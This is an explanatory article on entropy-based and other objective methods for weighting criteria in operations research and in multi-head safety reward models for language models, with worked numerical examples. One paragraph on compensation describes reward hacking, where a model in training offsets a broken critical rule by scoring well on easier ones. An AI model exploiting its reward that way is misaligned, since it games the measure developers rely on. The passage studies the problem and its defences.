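# Weighting Criteria by Their Spread: Entropy Weights in Operations Research and in Safety Reward Models

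## Combining several scores into one

Multi-criteria decision-making is the branch of operations research (the mathematical study of how organisations decide) that deals with options judged on several criteria at once. A car buyer, for example, compares price, comfort and safety, and the cheapest car is seldom the most comfortable. The simplest method is to score each option on every criterion, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Developers of AI language models do much the same when they train a model to give safe answers, rating each answer against a list of written safety rules and adding the ratings into a single reward.

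In both settings, people can set the weights according to what matters to them, or an analyst can calculate the weights from the scores alone. Several of these calculations use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, but some give more weight to criteria on which the scores differ widely and others give less.

### The weighted sum

The calculation starts from a decision matrix, a table with one row per option and one column per criterion. Higher values are better for benefit criteria, such as comfort, and lower values are better for cost criteria, such as price. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, use a matrix with four options and three criteria, weighted 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42.

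| Option | C1 (benefit) | C2 (benefit) | C3 (cost) | Rescaled scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.93 | 600 | 8.25 | 1.000, 0.857, 0.361 | 0.685 |
| A2 | 0.51 | 700 | 6.33 | 0.548, 1.000, 0.471 | 0.665 |
| A3 | 0.77 | 500 | 3.16 | 0.828, 0.714, 0.943 | 0.839 |
| A4 | 0.82 | 400 | 2.98 | 0.882, 0.571, 1.000 | 0.829 |

The raw columns have different units, so they need rescaling before anyone can add them. Here each benefit score is a fraction of the best score in its column: 600 on C2 becomes 600/700, or 0.857. For the cost criterion the fraction is turned over, with the lowest cost on top, and 8.25 becomes 2.98/8.25, or 0.361. Higher is now better everywhere. If $x_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of option $i$ on criterion $j$, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, the total for option $i$ is

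$$S_i = w_1 x_{i1} + w_2 x_{i2} + \dots + w_n x_{in}.$$

For A1 this gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.857 + 0.42 × 0.361 = 0.685.

A3 ranks first, although it is not the best on any single criterion. None of the four options beats another on all three criteria, so the ranking depends on the weights. Wang and Rangaiah also derive a second set of weights (0.627, 0.280 and 0.094) from the judgments of an imagined decision-maker who cares most about C1. Applying these weights to the same scores moves A1 from third place to first, with 0.900 against 0.807 for A3.

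A1 then ranks first despite having the worst cost of the four. In a weighted sum, good scores on some criteria can make up for a bad score on another, which is called compensation. Wang and Rangaiah count it among the method's limitations, since a decision-maker may not want a total to hide a serious weakness. One alternative is to raise each rescaled score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Under the original weights, this moves A1 from third to last because its score of 0.361 on C3 lowers the whole product.

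A criterion's influence, meaning how much it moves the final ranking, depends not only on its weight but also on the spread of its scores (how much they differ across the options) and on whether it tends to agree with the other criteria. If all four options had the same cost, C3 would add the same amount to every total and could not affect the order, whether its weight was 0.01 or 0.9.

*Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) divides the established methods for setting weights into subjective ones, which need a decision-maker's preferences, and objective ones, which use only the matrix of scores. The name "objective" is conventional and does not mean that the weights are correct, since a calculation on the scores contains no information about what anyone values. Objective methods are attractive because nobody has to defend a personal judgment. The *2025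 Southeast Asia Eleven Nations Influence Index Report* (2025), for example, adopts several of them expressly to avoid expert scoring. Another example is the entropy weight method, which a review cited in *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications* (2024) describes as the one most often called the most popular in the field.

### Reward models and preference pairs

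A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that measures how good the response is. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to human judgments and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes a simpler use, which is to generate several responses to one prompt and keep the highest-scoring one.

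The usual training data are preference pairs, which contain two responses to the same prompt, a "chosen" one that an annotator preferred and a "rejected" one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into probabilistic models of choice. The textbook also warns against treating them as ground truth. Two reasonable annotators can disagree, and an annotator may favour a confident but wrong response.

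The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate players from the results of their matches. If the reward model gives responses A and B the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the predictions. Developers test the finished model by measuring how often it gives the chosen response the higher reward, and they report that share as its accuracy.

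### Rating responses rule by rule

A single overall preference does not show which qualities of a response the annotator valued. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, give an example from OpenAI's own data collection. When ranking responses to people talking about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. A reward model fitted to such rankings can learn the same bias, and removing it often means collecting or relabelling data.

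Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour into narrow statements, such as whether a response contains a short apology or uses judgmental language, and had a language model grade each one. They observed that models classify specific points like these more accurately than they rate a whole response against a long policy. Accuracy still depended heavily on the grader. On statements the researchers had labelled by hand, it averaged 44% for the smallest model they tried and 94% for the largest. They then combined the grades in a weighted sum, with weights fitted to synthetic responses whose correct order they knew, and added the result to an ordinary reward for helpfulness.

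Disagreement among annotators is another reason to compare responses on many separate rules. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, and they list rule sets of different sizes: 19 safety categories in a dataset from Peking University, 21 general rules at OpenAI and 133 principles at Anthropic. A typical rule requires that a response not stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation.

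Developers can build the rules into the reward model itself by using a multi-head reward model, a neural network with one output, or head, for each rule. The model takes a prompt and a response and scores the response on each rule. A final step then combines the scores, usually as a weighted sum. The scores for a set of responses form a decision matrix, with a row for each response and a column for each rule.

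The two settings differ in what the weights are applied to and how they can be checked. An analyst with four options computes weights from those options and applies them to the same four, while a developer computes weights from thousands of rated responses and applies them to new ones. The developer usually also has preference pairs, and can check whether a rule's scores agree with what annotators chose. A plain decision matrix doesn't include any such choices to check against.

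*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still add or average ratings by default to produce a reward. The result is a weighted sum when someone specifies how important each criterion is. In the work it surveys, the weights come from the people who write the criteria, from preference data, from correlations among the criteria, or from adjustments made during training.

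*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. It scores an agent's behaviour on four dimensions: whether it uses tools safely, whether it passes safe inputs to them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps the user. The reward is a weighted average of these scores, with each weight between 0 and 3. The researchers chose the weights by comparing trial settings separately for harmful, sensitive and benign requests. With this reward, the average risk score of the model Qwen3-8B over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for the best competing method. Because this comparison is between whole reward designs, it does not show how much of the gain came from the weights.

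Compensation is more worrying here than in the choice of a car. With ten equally weighted rules scored from 0 to 1, a response that breaks one rule completely and satisfies the other nine still gets 0.9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. A language model in training can learn to exploit this, which is a form of reward hacking, or raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure. Loye and colleagues guard against it in part by marking some criteria as non-negotiable, so that violating one gives the whole dimension a penalty score.

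Equal weights do not give criteria equal influence here either. Fan and colleagues compared a judge model's average score for responses that satisfy a criterion with its average for responses that do not, and found that the gap varies by criterion. At the same nominal weight, a criterion with twice the gap contributes twice as much to the expected difference in reward.

### Shannon entropy

Claude Shannon introduced entropy into information theory in 1948 as a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

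$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i,$$

where an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Other bases only multiply every entropy by a constant.

A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 1/2, and its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since an observer can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. A fair die has six equally likely faces and an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. A die loaded to show a six half the time and each other face one time in ten has an entropy of 2.16 bits. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

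The formula contains only probabilities, so changing the six on a fair die to 600 leaves the entropy at 2.58 bits, even though the numbers are now much further apart.

### One word, two quantities

To compute the entropy of a column of scores, an analyst must first decide what to treat as the probabilities. Analysts in operations research and in reward modelling have made different choices.

The entropy weight method divides each option's score by the column total and treats the resulting shares as probabilities. Here, *share entropy* means the entropy of those shares. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name for setting the weights in a multi-head safety reward model. That method instead counts how often each rating occurs and takes the entropy of those frequencies, called *rating entropy* here. Both methods lower a criterion's weight as the entropy they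 use rises, but the two entropies can move in opposite directions, as two columns of four scores show.

| Scores in the column | Share entropy | Rating entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 bits | 0 bits |
| 1, 2, 4, 9 | 1.59 bits | 2.00 bits |

In the first column every option holds a quarter of the total, so share entropy is as high as it can be, and the entropy weight method gives the criterion no weight at all. The same column contains only one rating, so rating entropy is zero and ENCORE gives the criterion the larger weight. The second column reverses the order. The two formulas look alike, then, and disagree about spread. (Rating entropy follows spread only loosely: ratings split evenly between 1 and 9 have the same entropy as ratings split evenly between 5 and 6.)

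In operations research, the argument for giving more weight to criteria whose scores differ more is that they separate the options better and carry more information. Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020) present this argument in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making* and then question it. For safety ratings, Li and colleagues report that rules with higher rating entropy agreed less often with human preferences, and they treat high entropy as a sign of unreliability.

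Research on reward models also contains this disagreement. A year before ENCORE appeared at the AAAI conference, its first author published the data-adaptive rules paper, in which Li and colleagues select, for each pair of responses, the five rules relevant to the prompt on which the two responses differ most. They argue that large differences are the most informative. The question was still open in November 2026, when *RAR^2*, from Tencent's Hunyuan team and three universities, proposed a new test of which differences between responses a developer should trust.

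## Calculating weights with the entropy weight method

A criterion on which all options score the same cannot affect their ranking, however important it is. The entropy weight method therefore gives more weight to criteria whose scores differ more.

*Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) traces the method to Hwang and Yoon's *Multiple Attribute Decision Making* (1981), a survey of the field with a section on assessing weights. Mukhametzyanov's *Specific character of objective methods for determining weights of criteria* (2021) cites Milan Zeleny's 1982 work for the underlying idea of "contrast intensity", or how sharply the scores on a criterion differ. An analyst can measure this contrast with entropy or standard deviation.

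The observation behind the method covers only a criterion with no spread. It does not imply that a criterion with twice the spread should get twice the weight, or any other particular multiple. Entropy measures how well a criterion distinguishes between the options, but a criterion with little spread may still be essential, as Roszkowska (2026) explains in *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA*. Users of the method are often less careful. For instance, *Estimating indicator weights for the motor health of pre-school-aged children* (2026) calls it "free from subjective influence".

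### The calculation

The analyst starts by turning each column of the decision matrix into shares. With $m$ options, the share of option $i$ on criterion $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_{ij}}.$$

The share entropy of the criterion is then

$$E_j = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{ij}\ln p_{ij},$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. Dividing by $\ln m$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. It is 1 when all options hold equal shares and 0 when one option holds the whole total. The weight of each criterion is its distance from 1, as a fraction of all such distances:

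$$w_j = \frac{1-E_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-E_k)}.$$

The scores must not be negative, since a negative share has no logarithm. The formulas give these figures for the four options and three criteria that Wang and Rangaiah use, with costs left as they are.

| Criterion | Shares of A1 to A4 | $E$ | $1-E$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (benefit) | 0.307, 0.168, 0.254, 0.271 | 0.984 | 0.0159 | 0.163 |
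| C2 (benefit) | 0.273, 0.318, 0.227, 0.182 | 0.985 | 0.0151 | 0.155 |
| C3 (cost) | 0.398, 0.306, 0.153, 0.144 | 0.934 | 0.0661 | 0.681 |

Cost receives two thirds of the weight. With these weights, the cheapest option, A4, ranks first with a total of 0.914, ahead of A3 with 0.889. A3 ranked first under Wang and Rangaiah's original weights.

All three entropies are close to 1, and the largest is only about 5% higher than the smallest. The weights still differ by a factor of more than four, because each weight is proportional to 1 minus the criterion's entropy.

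A short expansion shows what those distances measure. Write each share as $(1+d_i)/m$, where $d_i$ is the option's relative deviation from the column mean. The deviations sum to zero, and for moderate values $(1+d_i)\ln(1+d_i)$ is close to $d_i + d_i^2/2$. Substituting this into the entropy formula gives

$$1 - E_j \approx \frac{CV_j^2}{2\ln m},$$

where $CV_j$ is the coefficient of variation, the column's standard deviation divided by its mean. The weight is therefore roughly proportional to the *square* of relative spread. C3 has a coefficient of variation of 43% and C1 one of 20%, so a little over twice the relative spread brings about four times the weight.

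Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2024), in *Impact of Normalization on Entropy-Based Weights in Hellwig's Method*, observed the same link in a comparison of education systems in the European Union. The coefficients of variation of their five indicators ranged from 8.4% for participation in early childhood education to 64.7% for adult participation in learning. By the approximation above, adult participation should get about 59 times the weight of early childhood participation, a ratio few people would defend as a judgment about education policy.

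Spread affects the final ranking a second time, because a criterion with more widely spread scores has more influence at any given weight. In the example, the rescaled scores on C3 have 1.7 times the standard deviation of those on C1, and the weight of C3 is more than four times as large. The contribution of C3 therefore varies about seven times as much as that of C1.

### A harmless pollutant with most of the weight

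Zhu, Tian and Yan found a case in which the method fails badly. They compared five water sources on three measures of pollution: sulfide, ammonia (NH₃) and CODMn, an index of oxidisable matter. Sulfide was at an "excellent" level in every source, so it gave no practical reason to prefer one over another, but the entropy weight method assigned it a weight of 0.743.

Sulfide got the largest possible value of $1-E$ because four of its five readings were zero. The remaining source held the entire column total, so its share was 1 and the share entropy was zero, the lowest possible value. The size of the one positive reading makes no difference, so a trace of sulfide would have produced the same result as a lethal dose.

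The paper's stated formula, applied to its own data, gives weights of about 0.70 for sulfide, 0.16 for CODMn and 0.14 for ammonia, not the printed figures. The paper also describes a larger $E$ as a sign of greater differentiation between the options, but in its formula a larger $E$ means less differentiation. Correcting these mistakes does not fix the method, because sulfide, which was harmless everywhere, still gets more than twice the weight of the other two pollutants together.

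The example shows that relative differences can diverge from practical ones, because shares record only how a total is divided among the options, not whether the differences are large enough to matter. Columns of mostly zeros are also common outside water quality. If violations are coded as 1 and everything else as 0, a safety rule that very few responses break produces such a column.

### Shifting and rescaling the scores

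Multiplying a column by a constant leaves every share unchanged, so prices in dollars or cents give the same weight. Roszkowska and Wachowicz show that, for the same reason, first dividing a column by its total or by the square root of its sum of squares does not change the weights.

Adding or subtracting a constant changes the shares, sometimes greatly. Suppose four schools have pass rates of 98%, 96%, 99% and 95%. The shares are almost equal, and $1-E$ is about 0.0001. The corresponding failure rates are 2%, 4%, 1% and 5%, for which $1-E$ is 0.108. Reporting the same results as failure rates therefore raises $1-E$, which determines the weight, about a thousandfold.

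This matters because analysts disagree about whether to subtract anything before calculating the shares. Roszkowska and Wachowicz describe two common variants that go by the same name. One calculates the shares directly from the original scores. The other starts with max–min scaling, which subtracts the lowest score in the column from each score and divides by the range, so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. (For cost criteria, the analyst subtracts each score from the highest one instead.) *Decision support framework for prioritizing labor protection measures to enhance workplace safety* (2026) applies the formula to the original matrix, while *The capacity and influencing factors of primary health care services in China* (2025) uses max–min scaling first.

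For Wang and Rangaiah's four options, max–min scaling changes the weights from 0.163, 0.155 and 0.681 to 0.293, 0.357 and 0.350, which cuts the weight on cost almost in half. With these new weights and the same rescaled scores, A3 regains first place, scoring 0.828 against 0.812 for A4. Knowing that an analyst used entropy weights is therefore not enough to determine which option ranks first.

Mukhametzyanov demonstrates the problem on a larger matrix of eight options and five criteria. The table shows the weights under three treatments of the same data, with cost criteria reversed in each. The third treatment divides each option's shortfall from the best score by the sum of all the shortfalls, then subtracts the result from 1.

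| Treatment before taking shares | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.160 | 0.079 | 0.612 | 0.121 |
| Max–min | 0.146 | 0.228 | 0.211 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Shortfall from the best | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.222 |

C4 has more than half of the weight in the top row and the smallest weight in the bottom row, while C1 rises from last to second. Mukhametzyanov also tried mapping every column onto an interval other than 0 to 1, such as 0.2 to 0.7, and found that the choice of interval could change how the criteria ranked by weight. Mukhametzyanov concluded that anyone able to manipulate the transformation can manipulate the weights.

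Max–min scaling has the merit of giving every criterion the same range, which makes the weights more equal, but the weights still depend on where the options lie within that range. For example, scaled scores of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 on one criterion and 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 on another are mirror images with the same standard deviation. Yet $1-E$ is 0.59 for the criterion whose scores bunch near the worst value and 0.21 for the one whose scores bunch near the best. Mukhametzyanov calls the assumption behind this extra weight "very controversial", and it is hard to see why a criterion should matter nearly three times as much because most options do badly on it.

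Small changes near the bottom of the range have especially large effects, because the slope of $-p\ln p$ is $-(\ln p + 1)$, which grows without limit as a share approaches zero. For example, Mukhametzyanov lowers one score on C1 from 85 to 72, just above the column's minimum of 71, and reports that the weight of C1 rises from 0.146 to 0.231. Recalculation gives 0.196 for that change alone, and the weight reaches 0.231 only if a second score also falls, from 81 to 73. In either case the entropy weight rises by a third or more, while the column's standard deviation stays at about 5.1 and a weight based on it hardly changes.

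Unstable weights can still produce a stable ranking. In the education study, the weights with and without max–min scaling had a compatibility of only 0.573 on an index where 1 means identical, but the final order of countries barely changed. Roszkowska and Wachowicz ranked the countries by their distance from an ideal one, and a country that does well on most indicators will stay near the top under many sets of weights. The order is more likely to change between alternatives with close scores, such as A3 and A4.

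### Changing the set of options

Because the weights are computed from the options, changing the options changes the weights. Mukhametzyanov compared the matrix above with a second group of eight options of the same kind, with scores in roughly the same ranges. The decision was the same, but with max–min scaling, C4 received a weight of 0.223 in the first group and 0.134 in the second. Replacing one option in the first group with one from the second raised the weight of C4 to 0.249.

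The order of the existing options can also change, which specialists call rank reversal. In the first group, option A2 ranked above A4. When Mukhametzyanov pooled all sixteen options, A4 ranked above A2, though neither had changed. Weights based on the standard deviation kept A2 ahead in the same pool, so the reversal depended on the entropy weights and not only on the rescaling of the scores. Similarly, a company's top two suppliers could switch places because a third submitted a bid.

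Mukhametzyanov suggests that the method appears to work well mainly when the criteria have similar distributions and similar variance. In those cases, however, the weights are nearly equal, so using equal weights would give much the same result.

### Proposed repairs

A simple remedy for zeros is to add a constant $C$ to every score before taking shares, so that no share is zero. Roszkowska and Wachowicz credit this formula to Zhu and colleagues. But for a column of four zeros and a 1, $1-E$ falls from 1 with no constant to 0.87 with $C = 0.01$, 0.41 with $C = 0.1$ and 0.03 with $C = 1$. An analyst can therefore give such a criterion almost any weight by changing $C$, and the scores provide no basis for choosing $C$.

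Mukhametzyanov's more basic objection is that entropy requires the probabilities of different states, and an option's share of a column total is not a probability. The paper proposes two ways to estimate probabilities from the distribution of the scores. The first fits a normal distribution to the column, divides the observed range into as many intervals as there are options, and uses the probability of each interval. The second sorts the scores and divides each gap between neighbours by the range. The second method has the advantage that shifting, stretching or reversing a column does not change these ratios.

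In both variants the weight still rises as entropy falls, but low entropy now means that scores bunch together. Scores spread evenly over their range have an entropy near 1 and get little weight, which runs against the original rationale. Under the gap variant, five options scoring 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have equal gaps and an entropy of exactly 1, so a criterion that separates every option from every other gets no weight. Scores of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5 have an entropy of 0.25 and get a large weight, although the criterion mainly separates one option from the rest. Rating entropy, which ENCORE uses, also favours bunched scores.

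The repairs also differ from each other in the weights and rankings they produce. For the first group of eight options, C4 has a weight of 0.221 with the fitted distribution and 0.182 with the gaps. Mukhametzyanov writes that all the variants rank this group the same way, but the paper's results put A2 first with the fitted distribution and A4 first with the gaps.

Other researchers have kept the original direction and looked for a steadier measure of spread. *A New Decision-Making Method Based on Shannon Entropy Analysis* (2025) argues that entropy weights often appear unreasonable and proposes an alternative based on dispersion. In *Rank reversal on entropy-based weighting methods*, Pala (2025) compared several entropy and diversity measures in a simulation and found that the Gini-Simpson index (one minus the sum of the squared shares) resisted rank reversal best and was less sensitive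 to how the scores were distributed. Squaring avoids the steep slope of the logarithm near zero, but the weights still change when the scores are shifted. If the index, scaled to run from 0 to 1, replaces share entropy in the weight formula, the weights become exactly proportional to the squared coefficient of variation, so pass rates and failure rates would still get very different weights.

Outliers are another target. Erbey, Fidan and Gündüz (2025), in *A Robust Hybrid Weighting Scheme Based on IQRBOW and Entropy for MCDM*, mix entropy weights with weights based on the interquartile range, the distance between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted column. A few extreme scores leave that distance almost unchanged. Their formula is

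$$w_j = \beta\, w_j^{\mathrm{IQR}} + (1-\beta)\, w_j^{\mathrm{entropy}},$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. They generated artificial matrices, replaced some of the scores with extreme values, and searched for the best $\beta$ over 1,000 repetitions of each scenario.

With ten options, ten criteria and no outliers, the best $\beta$ was 0.425, which gives entropy slightly more weight than interquartile range. When the researchers replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the scores with outliers, the best value was 1, which drops entropy. Without outliers, the best $\beta$ was 0.95 with fifteen criteria and 1 with twenty, although the paper's discussion gives a general range of 0.4 to 0.8 for scenarios without outliers.

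These results favor the interquartile range, but the test behind them is weak. Erbey and colleagues judged each mix mainly by the average score it produced in VIKOR, a ranking method in which lower scores are better. Because the weights are an input to that score, a mix can lower the average without bringing the ranking closer to a correct one, and the simulation had no correct ranking to compare with. Tang and Lin (2025) say in *Maximum Entropy-Minimum Residual Model* that weighting methods in general lack a gold standard.

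The interquartile range can also miss a rare nonzero score. If nine of ten options score zero on a criterion, both quartiles are zero and the criterion gets no weight. Share entropy gives the same criterion the largest possible $1-E$. Neither formula shows whether the tenth score is a measurement error or marks the one dangerous item in the set.

Some analysts delete outliers before calculating the weights, as in the study of children's motor health, which used box plots to find them. But deleting a score is a judgment, and it can change the weights as much as an expert's opinion would.

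Roszkowska recommends combining entropy weights with expert judgment. The motor health study does this with weights from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions. How much this helps depends on how extreme the entropy weights are. Suppose experts on the five water sources had given sulfide a weight of 0.2 and the other two pollutants 0.4 each. Averaging these with the recalculated entropy weights gives sulfide a weight of 0.45. Multiplying the two sets of weights and rescaling, which is also common, gives it 0.54. Sulfide still has the largest weight in both cases, although the experts considered it half as important as either of the others.

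## Calculating weights by other data-based methods

Weighting methods can use more of a decision matrix than the spread of each column. Some measure whether two criteria repeat each other, others how far the totals move when one criterion is missing, and others how much the best option on one criterion loses on the rest. pymcdm's *Objective weights*, part of the documentation of a Python library for multi-criteria decisions, lists eleven methods, including equal weights and the entropy weight method.

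A small example is enough to make the methods disagree. Four job applicants have scores out of 10 for maths, physics and an interview.

| Applicant | Maths | Physics | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 4 |

D has the highest scores in maths and physics and the lowest in the interview, while C comes second in all three. Maths and physics scores have a correlation of 0.98, so the physics scores add little information to the maths scores. Interview scores have a correlation of −0.38 with maths and −0.45 with physics.

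### Spread alone

The simplest alternative to entropy makes each weight proportional to the standard deviation $s_j$ of the column, usually after max–min scaling:

$$w_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

Weighting by standard deviation has the same purpose as weighting by entropy. For the applicants, the scaled columns have standard deviations of 0.373, 0.412 and 0.370, which give weights of 0.323, 0.357 and 0.320.

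Weights this close to equal are typical of small matrices, because max–min scaling limits how much the standard deviation can vary. With an even number $m$ of options, the largest possible standard deviation is $\sqrt{m/2}$ times the smallest, which is about 1.4 times for four options and twice for eight.

The main weakness also comes from the scaling, which stretches trivial differences to the full range. If the physics scores were 7.00, 7.01, 7.04 and 7.05, they would become 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, just as the actual scores of 3, 4, 7 and 8 do, and physics would keep its weight. Other scaling methods avoid this, but the weights then depend heavily on which method the analyst picks. Mukhametzyanov applied six methods to the same matrix of eight options, and the standard deviation weight of one criterion ranged from 0.135 to 0.411.

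*A New Decision-Making Method Based on Shannon Entropy Analysis* uses the coefficient of variation instead, making each weight proportional to the standard deviation divided by the mean. The paper calls this the dispersion-based weighting method and recommends it for being quicker than entropy and working with negative scores. Its suitability for negative scores is doubtful, because a column with a mean of zero has no coefficient of variation and a column with a negative mean gets a negative weight.

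In the paper's first example, a graduate compares four jobs on five criteria. Distance gets 2.9 times the weight of income with the new method and 8.6 times with entropy. The first ratio is close to the square root of the second, as the approximation for share entropy predicts.

It also has the same sensitivity to shifted scores. The paper prints the job security scores as 6, 7, 4 and 2 but uses 2, 1, 4 and 6 in its calculations, which are the same answers on a reversed seven-point scale. The standard deviation is 1.92 either way, but reversing the scale lowers the mean from 4.75 to 3.25, so job security gets a weight of 0.208 instead of the 0.152 that the printed scores would give.

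Several other methods also measure relative spread. The angular method in pymcdm uses the angle between a criterion's column and a column of equal scores, and the tangent of that angle is the coefficient of variation. The Gini method divides the average difference between pairs of options by twice the mean.

LOPCOW (logarithmic percentage change-driven objective weighting), which dates from 2022, is more surprising. It scales each column by max–min, divides the root mean square of the scores by their standard deviation, and makes the weight proportional to the logarithm of the result. Because the mean square equals the squared mean $\bar{x}_j^2$ plus the variance, this simplifies to

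$$w_j \propto \ln\!\left(1+\frac{\bar{x}_j^2}{s_j^2}\right),$$

which *falls* as relative spread rises. Scaled scores of 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 get about 3.2 times the weight of their mirror image, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, which is the column that entropy weights favour. Even within operations research, then, methods that all carry the label "objective" disagree about which way spread should count.

### CRITIC and redundant criteria

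None of these methods would notice if an analyst entered the same criterion twice. Both copies would get the full weight, and whatever they measure would count double. CRITIC (criteria importance through intercriteria correlation), which Diakoulaki and colleagues (1995) introduced in *Determining objective weights in multiple criteria problems*, tries to correct for this by combining spread with correlation:

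$$q_j = s_j \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1 - r_{jk}), \qquad w_j = \frac{q_j}{\sum_k q_k}.$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$. A criterion perfectly correlated with $j$ adds 0 to the sum, an uncorrelated one adds 1, and one with a perfect negative correlation adds 2.

| Criterion | $s_j$ | Sum of $1-r_{jk}$ | $q_j$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.373 | 1.40 | 0.522 | 0.240 |
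| Physics | 0.412 | 1.47 | 0.608 | 0.279 |
| Interview | 0.370 | 2.83 | 1.046 | 0.481 |

CRITIC gives the interview almost half of the weight, even though it has the smallest standard deviation, because the other two criteria largely vary together. This changes which candidate ranks first. With standard deviation weights, D leads with 0.680 and C scores 0.661. With CRITIC weights, C leads with 0.624 and D drops to third with 0.519.

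CRITIC corrects well for a duplicate among three criteria, but it corrects less as the number of criteria grows. Suppose an analyst has 20 unrelated criteria with equal spread and enters one of them twice. The two copies together should get 1/20 of the weight, or 0.050. Standard deviation weights give them 0.095, and CRITIC still gives them 0.091 because each copy has a correlation of 1 with only one criterion and zero with the other 19. For a long list of safety rules, merging duplicates by hand would reduce double counting far more than CRITIC does.

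The original formula gives a criterion more weight when it correlates negatively with the others, on the assumption that a conflicting criterion gives the decision-maker information the others do not. Mukhametzyanov argues that negative correlation should not increase a weight and replaces $r_{jk}$ with its absolute value, so that any strong correlation, positive or negative, counts as redundancy.

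Using the absolute values of the correlations can change the weights a great deal. Suppose delivery services are compared on speed, cheapness and politeness, all with equal spread. Speed and cheapness have a correlation of −0.9, and politeness is uncorrelated with both. The original formula gives speed and cheapness weights of 0.372 each and politeness 0.256. With absolute values, politeness gets 0.476 and the other two get 0.262 each.

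One reason to use absolute values is that a service's speed largely predicts its price, so the two columns contain little more information than one. But in a weighted sum, opposed criteria partly cancel, while criteria that agree reinforce each other and dominate the total, so an analyst who wants to balance the criteria's influence has a reason to keep the sign. The signed version needs more care with costs, because forgetting to reverse a cost column turns a conflict into an agreement and changes the weights.

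In *A New Approach for the Measurement of Criterion Weights*, Altıntaş (2024) argues that weights should reflect similarity between criteria as well as contrast, whereas CRITIC counts only contrast. The proposal is modelled on DEMATEL, a method based on expert opinion in which a criterion gains weight from its links to others, whether positive or negative. A strong positive correlation therefore lowers a criterion's weight in CRITIC but counts toward it in this proposal. Which treatment is right depends on whether the analyst regards agreement between criteria as repetition or as confirmation, and the data cannot settle that.

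CRITIC's main weakness with noisy data comes from the same formula. Random error in a criterion weakens its correlations with the others, and CRITIC gives more weight to weakly correlated criteria. If random error were added to the physics scores until it made up half their variance, their expected correlation with maths would fall from 0.98 to about 0.69. The formula would count that error as independent information, just as it would count a column of random numbers as the least redundant criterion.

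### MEREC and the effect of removing a criterion

*A Comprehensive Review of the Novel Weighting Methods for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Ayan, Abacıoğlu and Basilio, 2023) describes several newer methods, including MEREC (method based on the removal effects of criteria), which dates from 2021. MEREC scores every option on all criteria, rescores them with one criterion left out at a time, and gives the most weight to the criterion whose removal changes the scores most. Ayan and colleagues contrast this with methods that use only the variation within each criterion.

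The calculation compares each score with the worst in its column. For a benefit criterion, let $u_{ij}$ be the lowest score in the column divided by the option's own score. For a cost, it is the option's cost divided by the highest cost. The overall performance of option $i$ on $n$ criteria is

$$T_i = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |\ln u_{ij}|\right).$$

The analyst then recalculates the performance without criterion $j$, which gives $T_i^{(-j)}$, and adds up the changes over all options:

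$$R_j = \sum_i \left|T_i^{(-j)} - T_i\right|, \qquad w_j = \frac{R_j}{\sum_k R_k}.$$

D's maths score is four times the lowest, so its distance from the worst is ln 4, or 1.39. The distances are 0.98 for physics and zero for the interview, so D's performance is ln(1 + 2.37/3), or 0.582. Without maths it falls to 0.283, a change of 0.299. Summed over all four applicants, the changes are 0.689 for maths, 0.438 for physics and 0.311 for the interview. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.479, 0.304 and 0.216.

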